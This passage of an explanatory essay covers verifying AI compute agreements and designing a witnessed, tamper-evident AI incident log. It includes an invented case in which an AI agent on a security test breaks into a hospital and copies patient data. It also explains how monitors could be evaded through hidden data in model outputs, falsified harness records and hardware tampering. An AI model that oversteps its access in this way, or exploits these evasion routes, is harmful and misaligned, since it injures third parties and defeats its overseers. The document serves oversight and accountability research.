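which gives n = 771. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would need only ten chips for a year, and finding it among 100,000 would take about 24,300 inspections.

The calculation guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation.

Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With ten times as many chips, finding a run of the same size would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

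Checking the register is a simpler sampling problem. Suppose an owner has left 1% of the chips in a data centre off the register, but they stand in the same racks as the rest. Each time inspectors pick a chip at random and look up its serial number, they have a 99% chance of drawing a registered one. The chance that m draws find at least one unregistered chip is about

1 − 0.99ᵐ.

This is 63% for 100 chips, 95% for 300 and 99% for 460. In a large data centre, the result depends on the hidden share and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

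To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to sample chips from the racks. If they choose serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, they will never draw an unregistered one. That method detects a different fraud, in which the owner has sold or moved a chip that is still on the register. A thorough inspection would use both methods.

Neither method finds chips at an undeclared site. If the owner has moved the same 1% to a warehouse that inspectors don't know about, inspectors could examine every chip at the declared sites and still find nothing. They would need other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use or the manufacturer's sales records. If a factory sold 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors can account for only 99,000, they know that 1,000 are missing, but not where they are.

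Sales records help because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But Shavit noted that owners already had hundreds of thousands of older chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to locate some of them.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Later proposals rely less on software inside the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying international AI agreements. Five use tamper-proof cameras, four use cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and four include monitoring devices both on the chip and outside it. The comparison builds on a plan by Scher and colleagues to gather chips into monitored facilities so inspectors have fewer places to watch.

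Some of these methods could be used sooner for export controls, where a seller wants to know if a buyer has passed restricted chips on to someone else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. A seller could also demand at short notice that a buyer send back a randomly chosen chip. If a buyer had secretly resold 1% of a shipment, 100 such requests would have the same 63% chance of catching it, but each request takes a working chip out of service.

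| Method | What it could show | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Which chips are there | Ready to use |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Where exported chips are | Relatively established |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | Whether the buyer still has it | New idea |
| Weight snapshots taken by the chip's software | Which training run used the chip | Design from 2023 |
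| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Whether undeclared results left the data centre | Design, with a software simulation |

The rating for physical inspection comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also warns that inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It cites Brundage and colleagues, who judged that the most demanding level of AI audit is not yet feasible. That level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware.

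The gateway in the last row is the closest to Simmons's problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, building on earlier plans for network taps. Their gateway would sit on every cable to the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
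2. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
3. The data centre's owner stores the contents.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared computation and compares the results without showing the data to the inspector.

Some header fields must contain random numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them, just as a dishonest signer can with ElGamal's r. The two sides therefore choose the numbers together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result if the other's number is random.

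The owner also has to be sure that the inspector receives only hashes. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, sends the owner a copy of the light in the inspector's cable, so the owner can recompute every hash. Other splitters let the inspector check the owner's equipment. As in Simmons's 1988 solution, each side needs to trust only its own components.

By the same formula as before, if the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The hashes could also help an investigator establish whether a company had handed over all its transcripts, which no outsider could do for Anthropic's archive in 2026.

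The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Tiny differences in chip arithmetic can change which word a model picks, so the checking facility has to tolerate small mismatches, and an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one), based on a test by Rinberg and colleagues on an open model with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

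This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. Software that makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable could bring the leak close to zero, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models. Faked hardware failures, another way to signal, would carry only about one kilobit a day.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data centre link often carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that run at the higher speed, so closing this gap looks like an ordinary engineering problem. The team expects a demonstration device to cost a few months' pay for a small group of engineers, plus comparatively little for parts.

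Even a perfect gateway would detect only what leaves the data centre by the monitored cables, not what happens inside. A hidden radio link or an undeclared site would bypass it.

### Secrets, cost, tampering and surveillance

AI companies would object that inspectors could steal valuable trade secrets, including weights, training data and code, and in a treaty the inspector may work for a rival state. Hashes answer much of this objection because they reveal none of this material. Shavit also suggests removing the chips' storage and taking them to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. But checking a hash eventually requires the original data, so the secrecy of the whole system depends on the facility that does the checking, whose design Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

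Most of the burden falls on the owner. Each snapshot pauses a chip, and the thousands of others in the same run may have to wait. The gateway's owner must store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement requires, though the team expects storage to be a negligible share of a modern data centre's cost. Shavit also saw no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would therefore exempt some chips at first, which an owner could misuse.

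Hardware attacks are a more serious problem. Shavit accepted in 2023 that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation, and attacks such as TEE.fail have since demonstrated this on real servers. Shavit argues that most attacks damage the chip in ways a later inspection would reveal. This is less convincing for attacks like Battering RAM, which use an added device that an owner might be able to remove before inspectors arrive. Cankaya's team avoids relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable state hasn't altered a chip during design or manufacture.

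Governments could also use such a system to watch their own citizens. Shavit limits monitoring to specialised data-centre chips for this reason, and considers policing personal computers unacceptable. This limit means the system would miss small training runs and anyone who copies a finished model and runs it on ordinary graphics cards.

The gateway creates a privacy problem because the traffic it records includes customers' conversations with the AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each request to protect users, whereas Cankaya's design requires the data centre to keep it. An inspector would see only hashes, but a court or security service could demand the stored conversations, and an intruder could steal them. A shorter storage period would reduce that risk but leave inspectors less time to ask for the data behind a hash.

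## A worked design for a witnessed AI incident log

This illustrative design combines parts that others have proposed or already use, and its three organisations are invented. Alder is an AI company, Birch is the cloud provider whose machines run Alder's models, and Cedar is a hospital group that one of Alder's AI agents breaks into. Each keeps its records private and publishes only commitments to them. Witnesses confirm that everyone sees the same commitments, and auditors can make the organisations open the records.

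One reason to have three record-keepers is that they hold different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an incident in which the firm using a model could collect prompts and records of tool use, but only the model's provider could supply the weights.

A more important reason is that a company's own record can be false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what it does. The experiment made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other half. The harness protected each record with its own hash chain, and all 28 chains verified. The experiment also kept a separate ledger outside the harness. On one set of runs, comparing the harness's records with this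 ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records.

In this design, Birch keeps the second ledger. All traffic between Alder's agents and the outside world has to pass through a gateway that Birch runs, and Birch records that traffic.

### Salted commitments every hour

Alder and Birch each file one entry an hour in a shared public log, covering everything they recorded in the previous hour. Alder prepares its entry like this:

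1. It converts each record to a fixed format. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that two systems can otherwise write the same event as different bytes and get different hashes.
2. It picks a new random 32-byte salt for each record and computes HMAC(salt, hash(record)), where HMAC is a standard keyed hash. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, uses the same construction.
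3. It arranges the results in a small Merkle tree and publishes only the root, as Brömme suggests for large numbers of events.
4. It stores the records and salts privately.

To open a record, Alder gives the auditor the record, its salt and an inclusion proof, and the auditor recomputes the root. *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024) describes the two properties this relies on. The commitment is binding, so Alder can't open it to a different record, and it is hiding, so nobody can work out an unopened record from it.

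The salts are necessary to keep unopened records hidden. Opening one record reveals the commitments next to it in the tree, because the inclusion proof contains them. If one of those commitments covered a standard sentence with one of a million possible patient numbers, and had no salt, anyone could hash all million versions and see which one matched.

The shared log follows SCITT, an architecture for signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the architecture and was published as a standard in March 2026. Each filer gets a receipt for its entry. In a draft, Mih (2026) proposes that each organisation run its own log and send checkpoints to outside witnesses, but a shared log makes missing entries easier to spot.

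Seven witnesses, each under a different government, check the log, and users require cosignatures from at least five of them. By the usual quorum arithmetic, this design tolerates two dishonest or two absent witnesses. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes witness cosigning for records of AI agents.

Only auditors appointed by a regulator or a court can demand the log's contents. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that each organisation continuously publish the roots of its logs but disclose the records only under legal process.

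Cedar can't take part in the hourly filing, because nobody knows in advance which organisation an agent will harm. Instead, it has to file a commitment to its server logs within 24 hours of discovering an incident. According to Brömme, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, sets the same deadline for an early warning.

### Numbered entries and empty ones

Austria already applies some of these ideas to shops. Its *Cash Register Security Regulation* (2015) requires a register to number every sale and sign it together with the previous sale's signature. The register must also sign a receipt for zero euros at the end of each month. Tax officials can ask for a zero receipt at any time and scan it to check the signature, according to RetailForce, a supplier of cash register software.

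The incident log needs regular empty entries for the same reason. If Alder filed only when it had something to record, an hour with no entry could mean that nothing had happened or that Alder was hiding something. With compulsory hourly entries, Alder has to sign a commitment to the statement "no records" for a quiet hour, which an auditor can later disprove if it was false. An empty entry looks like any other from outside, so the log doesn't reveal when Alder is busy. A public log of encryption keys described on Transparency.dev similarly publishes a new checkpoint every day, even if nobody has added a key.

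When an incident is discovered, the organisations also file reports. The report format follows *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which recommends linking initial, follow-up and final reports by a shared ID and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

| Field | Alder's hourly entry | Alder's incident report | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filer | Alder, with its signature | Alder, with its signature | Brömme |
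| Sequence number | 1,767 | 1, in a separate series | Austrian regulation |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 1,766 | None | Austrian regulation |
| Period | 14 March 2028, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC | The same hour | Austrian regulation, which requires a date and time |
| Commitment | To every record from that hour | To the full report | *PCM* |
| Number of records | In the commitment, not public | Not needed | Austrian regulation, which encrypts the sales total |
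| Incident ID and status | None | 2028-0093, initial | *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* |
| Certainty | None | 300 patients affected, estimated | *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* |

Alder's hourly series began at midnight on 1 January 2028, so anyone can calculate that the entry for this hour must be number 1,767. A thousand companies filing hourly would produce about 8.8 million entries a year, a small number for a certificate log.

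### An invented incident

| Date and time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 March, 14:20 | During a security test, Alder's agent finds an open internet connection, enters Cedar's appointment system and copies patient data |
| 14 March, 15:12 | Alder and Birch file their usual entries, unaware of the intrusion |
| 14 March, 15:15 | Five witnesses have cosigned a checkpoint that includes both entries |
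| 2 April, 09:10 | Cedar notices an unfamiliar login in its server logs |
| 2 April, 17:00 | Cedar files an initial report and a commitment to its server logs |
| 3 April | Birch traces the connection to Alder's account and tells Alder |
| 5 April | Alder files its initial report and estimates that 300 patients are affected |
| 12 April | Auditors demand the records of all three organisations for the hour of the intrusion |
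| 20 April | The auditors find 41 connections to Cedar in Birch's records and in Cedar's, but only 38 in Alder's transcript |
| 2 May | Alder files a final report, which blames the missing three on a restart of its logging program and raises the number of patients to 340 |

The auditors have commitments from the day of the intrusion, three weeks before anyone at Alder knew about it. As far as is known, METR had nothing comparable for Anthropic's transcripts in 2026. Cedar's server logs are weaker evidence, because somebody could have altered them in the 19 days before Cedar filed. But they match Birch's records, which date from 14 March.

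The auditors can't tell from the commitments alone whether the restart was an accident. They would have to examine the logging program's own records and ask why it restarted when it did.

### Edited transcripts and missing incidents

Suppose Alder edits its transcript in April to remove a reckless decision by the agent. The auditors discover this when Alder opens the transcript, because the edited text doesn't match the commitment. But Alder could have made the change undetected in the 52 minutes between the break-in and the hourly entry. It could also say it has lost the transcript or the salt. The auditors would then know that a record is missing but not what it contained, so the rules should treat failure to open a record as a breach in itself.

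Hiding the whole incident is easier. Alder could file its hourly entry but leave the agent's run out of it. The entry numbers would be complete and the signatures valid, so the witnesses would have no reason to refuse to sign. If Alder skipped the entry instead, any monitor could see the gap in the numbers.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't make up for missing independent records. Suppose a company claims that all of its agent's actions followed a policy. If the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record, the evidence would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so no sound method of checking can confirm it. A single authenticated violation would still disprove it.

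Birch's gateway supplies the independent record in this case. Auditors can compare it with Alder's record without waiting for an incident, looking for actions missing from either. If Alder left something out of 1% of its hourly entries, comparing 300 randomly chosen hours would give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one incomplete entry.

An agent that used a route Birch doesn't monitor would appear in neither record. Auditors may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing. Suppose Alder recorded 80 actions, Birch recorded 60, and 48 appear in both. Alder recorded 48 of Birch's 60, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, there were about 100 in total. The two records together contain 92 of them, so about eight are missing from both.

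Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly killing and restarting the programs that carried the logs. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 that Theodoro had set aside because of problems with them. Without a record of the final state of the system the agents had acted on, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs, so Cedar's records could matter a great deal.

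The method works badly against deliberate concealment. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that didn't show up in the final state. The estimated range then contained the true number in only about 19% of tests, and nothing in the result showed the error. A company could cause the same error on purpose by hiding particular actions.

### Two versions, or many

Suppose the log's operator shows a ministry one set of entries and the public another. If no more than two witnesses are dishonest, at most one version can get the five cosignatures it needs. Users' software rejects any version without them, and the two conflicting checkpoints would prove misconduct. The operator could still delay both versions by not sending them to the witnesses.

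Alder might simply give the ministry a different transcript from the one it publishes. The two can't both match the commitment, so anyone with the opening data can identify the false one. Alder could still publish only harmless excerpts. The public would know from the tree that other records exist, but only the auditors could demand to see them.

Alder could also cheat with valid commitments. Before it knows what Birch and Cedar have recorded, it could write four contradictory accounts of the incident and commit to all of them. Later, it could open whichever account fitted best and never mention the others. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar problem with software, where a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. It recommends that whoever relies on the results specify in advance which audits they require.

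Sequence numbers help because Alder gets only one entry per hour and can't hide that it filed others. But it could put all four accounts in the same hour's tree. The auditors therefore have to choose what Alder opens, and they need the power to open the whole tree so that they can find the other three accounts. Alder might still file a few versions through a company that nobody connects with it. A rule that only commitments filed under Alder's own name count would make those versions useless.

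### Staged incidents and captured witnesses

A staged incident is harder to detect. Suppose Alder and Cedar arrange a harmless break-in so that Alder can demonstrate how well it responds. The agent really connects to Cedar, so all three sets of records agree, and neither the witnesses nor the monitors find anything wrong. The auditors might find the staging instruction in Alder's records, unless Alder gave it in an unrecorded conversation.

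If Cedar invented a break-in by itself, the auditors could catch it more easily, because Birch's records from 14 March would contain no matching connections and Cedar couldn't add them afterwards.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest limiting what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence. With a protected record from a single organisation, investigators could describe only what it recorded. To claim that a factor caused the harm, they would also have to rerun the events without it. To name a responsible party, they would also need supporting records from independent organisations. These limits would prevent some false accusations, but an incident staged by several organisations together could pass every test.

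Witnesses can also fail together if they answer to the same government. A government that controls three of the seven can halt the log or help its operator show two versions. If it controls all seven, the cosignatures give no protection against that government, although users can't distinguish them from those of independent witnesses.

Somebody has to check who owns and governs each witness before users rely on it. Finding seven independent witnesses would mean recruiting new organisations, since the main networks had only about four independent ones in late 2026.

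If a captured log later removed an entry, Alder, Birch and Cedar would still have their receipts. A receipt that conflicts with a later checkpoint would prove the removal to anyone in another country who saw both. The receipts wouldn't protect people whom the government could stop from comparing them with the checkpoint.

### How incident records differ from certificates

| | Certificate | Incident record |
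|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes | Can include thousands of actions and several organisations' logs |
| Format | The same basic fields for every website | Depends on the system and the incident |
| Secrecy | Meant to be public | May contain personal data, trade secrets and unrepaired security holes |
| Who can recognise a false one | Usually the domain's owner | Perhaps someone with an independent record |
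| Agreement about its meaning | Usually easy, since the owner ordered it or didn't | People can read the same transcript differently, as Anthropic did in July and September 2026 |
| If nobody logs it | Major browsers reject it | Usually nothing happens |

The last row matters most. A CA logs certificates because its customers want their websites to open in a browser. A company that has an incident usually gains nothing by logging it, and may avoid bad publicity, fines and lawsuits if nobody finds out. Refusing to accept unlogged incident reports would make this worse, because the company would not write a report at all.

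An enforcer therefore has to control something the company wants and make continuous logging a condition for getting it. Medical journals used this approach to get clinical trials registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its journals would publish only registered trials. Viergever (2015) reports that registrations rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013. The number of registrations per published trial report rose fivefold.

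ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* now recommends that all medical journals require trials to be registered by the time the first patient consents. Researchers must therefore register a trial before they know whether they will like the results, just as Alder files its hourly entries before anyone knows of an incident. But the rule has little effect on a sponsor that doesn't want to publish.

### Who could enforce the rule

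A regulator could make hourly log entries a condition of selling models, inspect the records without waiting for an incident, and fine companies for gaps. Austria has a similar system for shops. However, current laws on reporting AI incidents don't require copies of logs to be kept outside the company, and a regulator may not have the staff to read the records it can inspect. A government that uses a company's models for defence might also prefer to keep an incident secret.

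Courts could give less weight to a transcript that a company had never committed to, or assume that a record the company can't open would have counted against it. This would give companies a reason to file early, because they might need the record for their own defence. But a court can act only once somebody has noticed the harm and sued, perhaps years later. Sardianos and colleagues point out that the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability that would have helped claimants establish causation. Smaller companies might also lose cases just because they couldn't afford good logging.

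An insurer could refuse to cover a company that doesn't keep its log entries up to date, or refuse to pay for an incident if its records are missing. Insurers already have a financial interest in learning about risks. But an insurer may prefer a quiet settlement to a public investigation, and the largest AI companies could do without insurance.

Cloud providers could come closest to doing what browsers do. Birch could check every hour that Alder has a receipt for its latest entry and stop running Alder's models if the receipt is missing. No court or regulator could react as quickly. But Alder is a valuable customer, some cloud providers compete with AI companies or invest in them, and an AI company with its own data centres has no outside provider. Birch might also have to give evidence about an incident it had helped to cause, for example by misconfiguring the connection.

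Other governments could demand access to the records as a condition for letting a model into their markets, or write the requirement into a treaty. They would have less reason than Alder's own government to protect the company. But their auditors could use that access to steal trade secrets or learn about security holes, and Alder's government might forbid the company to cooperate. A foreign government could more safely host a witness, which receives only signed checkpoints and hashes.

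None of these candidates is both as fast as a browser and as independent of the company it checks. The least bad arrangement may be for a regulator to set the rule, cloud providers to check receipts and courts to handle disputed records. Buyers can also help with little effort. Zhao suggests that they ask AI companies who writes each record and whether the buyer's own auditor can see it.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

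Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log, but people often have a legal right to have their data deleted. Blockchains raise the same problem. In its guidelines on them, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) says that a salted hash of personal data is still personal data, and that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking data protection law.

The EDPB accepts salted hashing as a partial remedy. The company keeps the original data and a long random salt outside the blockchain, and later deletes the salt. Nobody should then be able to link the remaining hash to the person, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function is still secure. The EDPB generally considers a hash without a salt or secret key inadequate protection on a public blockchain.

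Alder can therefore delete one patient's record and its salt. The commitment stays in the tree, so the inclusion proofs for the other records still work. But the auditors can never open the deleted record, and a dishonest company could use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence.

The log needs a minimum storage period for this reason, and an incident report should suspend deletion of the relevant records until the auditors have finished. Sardianos and colleagues consider the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act short, given how long intrusions can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. They recommend keeping commitments for years, which takes little storage, even if companies delete the contents sooner. Alder should log each deletion, much as Austrian cash registers record each cancellation as a separate transaction.

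### Can a witnessed record make a lie more convincing?

One objection to the whole design is that five cosignatures could make a false entry look official. The witnesses have checked only that new entries were added without changing earlier ones, but a journalist or a minister might think they had confirmed that the entry was true. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident record for work done with AI, acknowledges that its log documents what someone recorded, which may not be what happened.

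Dai and colleagues found that readers are bad at judging such records. AI models that reviewed the records overestimated the share of evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words, with errors of 18 to 55 percentage points. Human readers recognised only 37% of the altered records. Cosignatures would plausibly make readers more trusting, but the researchers didn't test this.

The best reply is that a liar who makes a commitment has to choose a story early. Alder had to commit to its account on 14 March, before it could find out what Birch and Cedar had recorded. If the account was false, Alder signed the false version and can't change it to fit their records. Valsorda describes transparency logs as a way for an operator to "stake their reputation to borrow time" while other people check the entries.

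This reply depends on somebody checking, and the certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unread for months. It is also much weaker if nobody else kept a record. The log should therefore label every entry as unchecked until auditors have compared it with an independent record. The auditors could then use Zhao's three verdicts, "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". In the invented case, they would mark Alder's claim to have recorded every connection as contradicted, because three of the 41 connections are missing. Alder's claim that the restart was an accident would stay undecidable until they found evidence from outside Alder.
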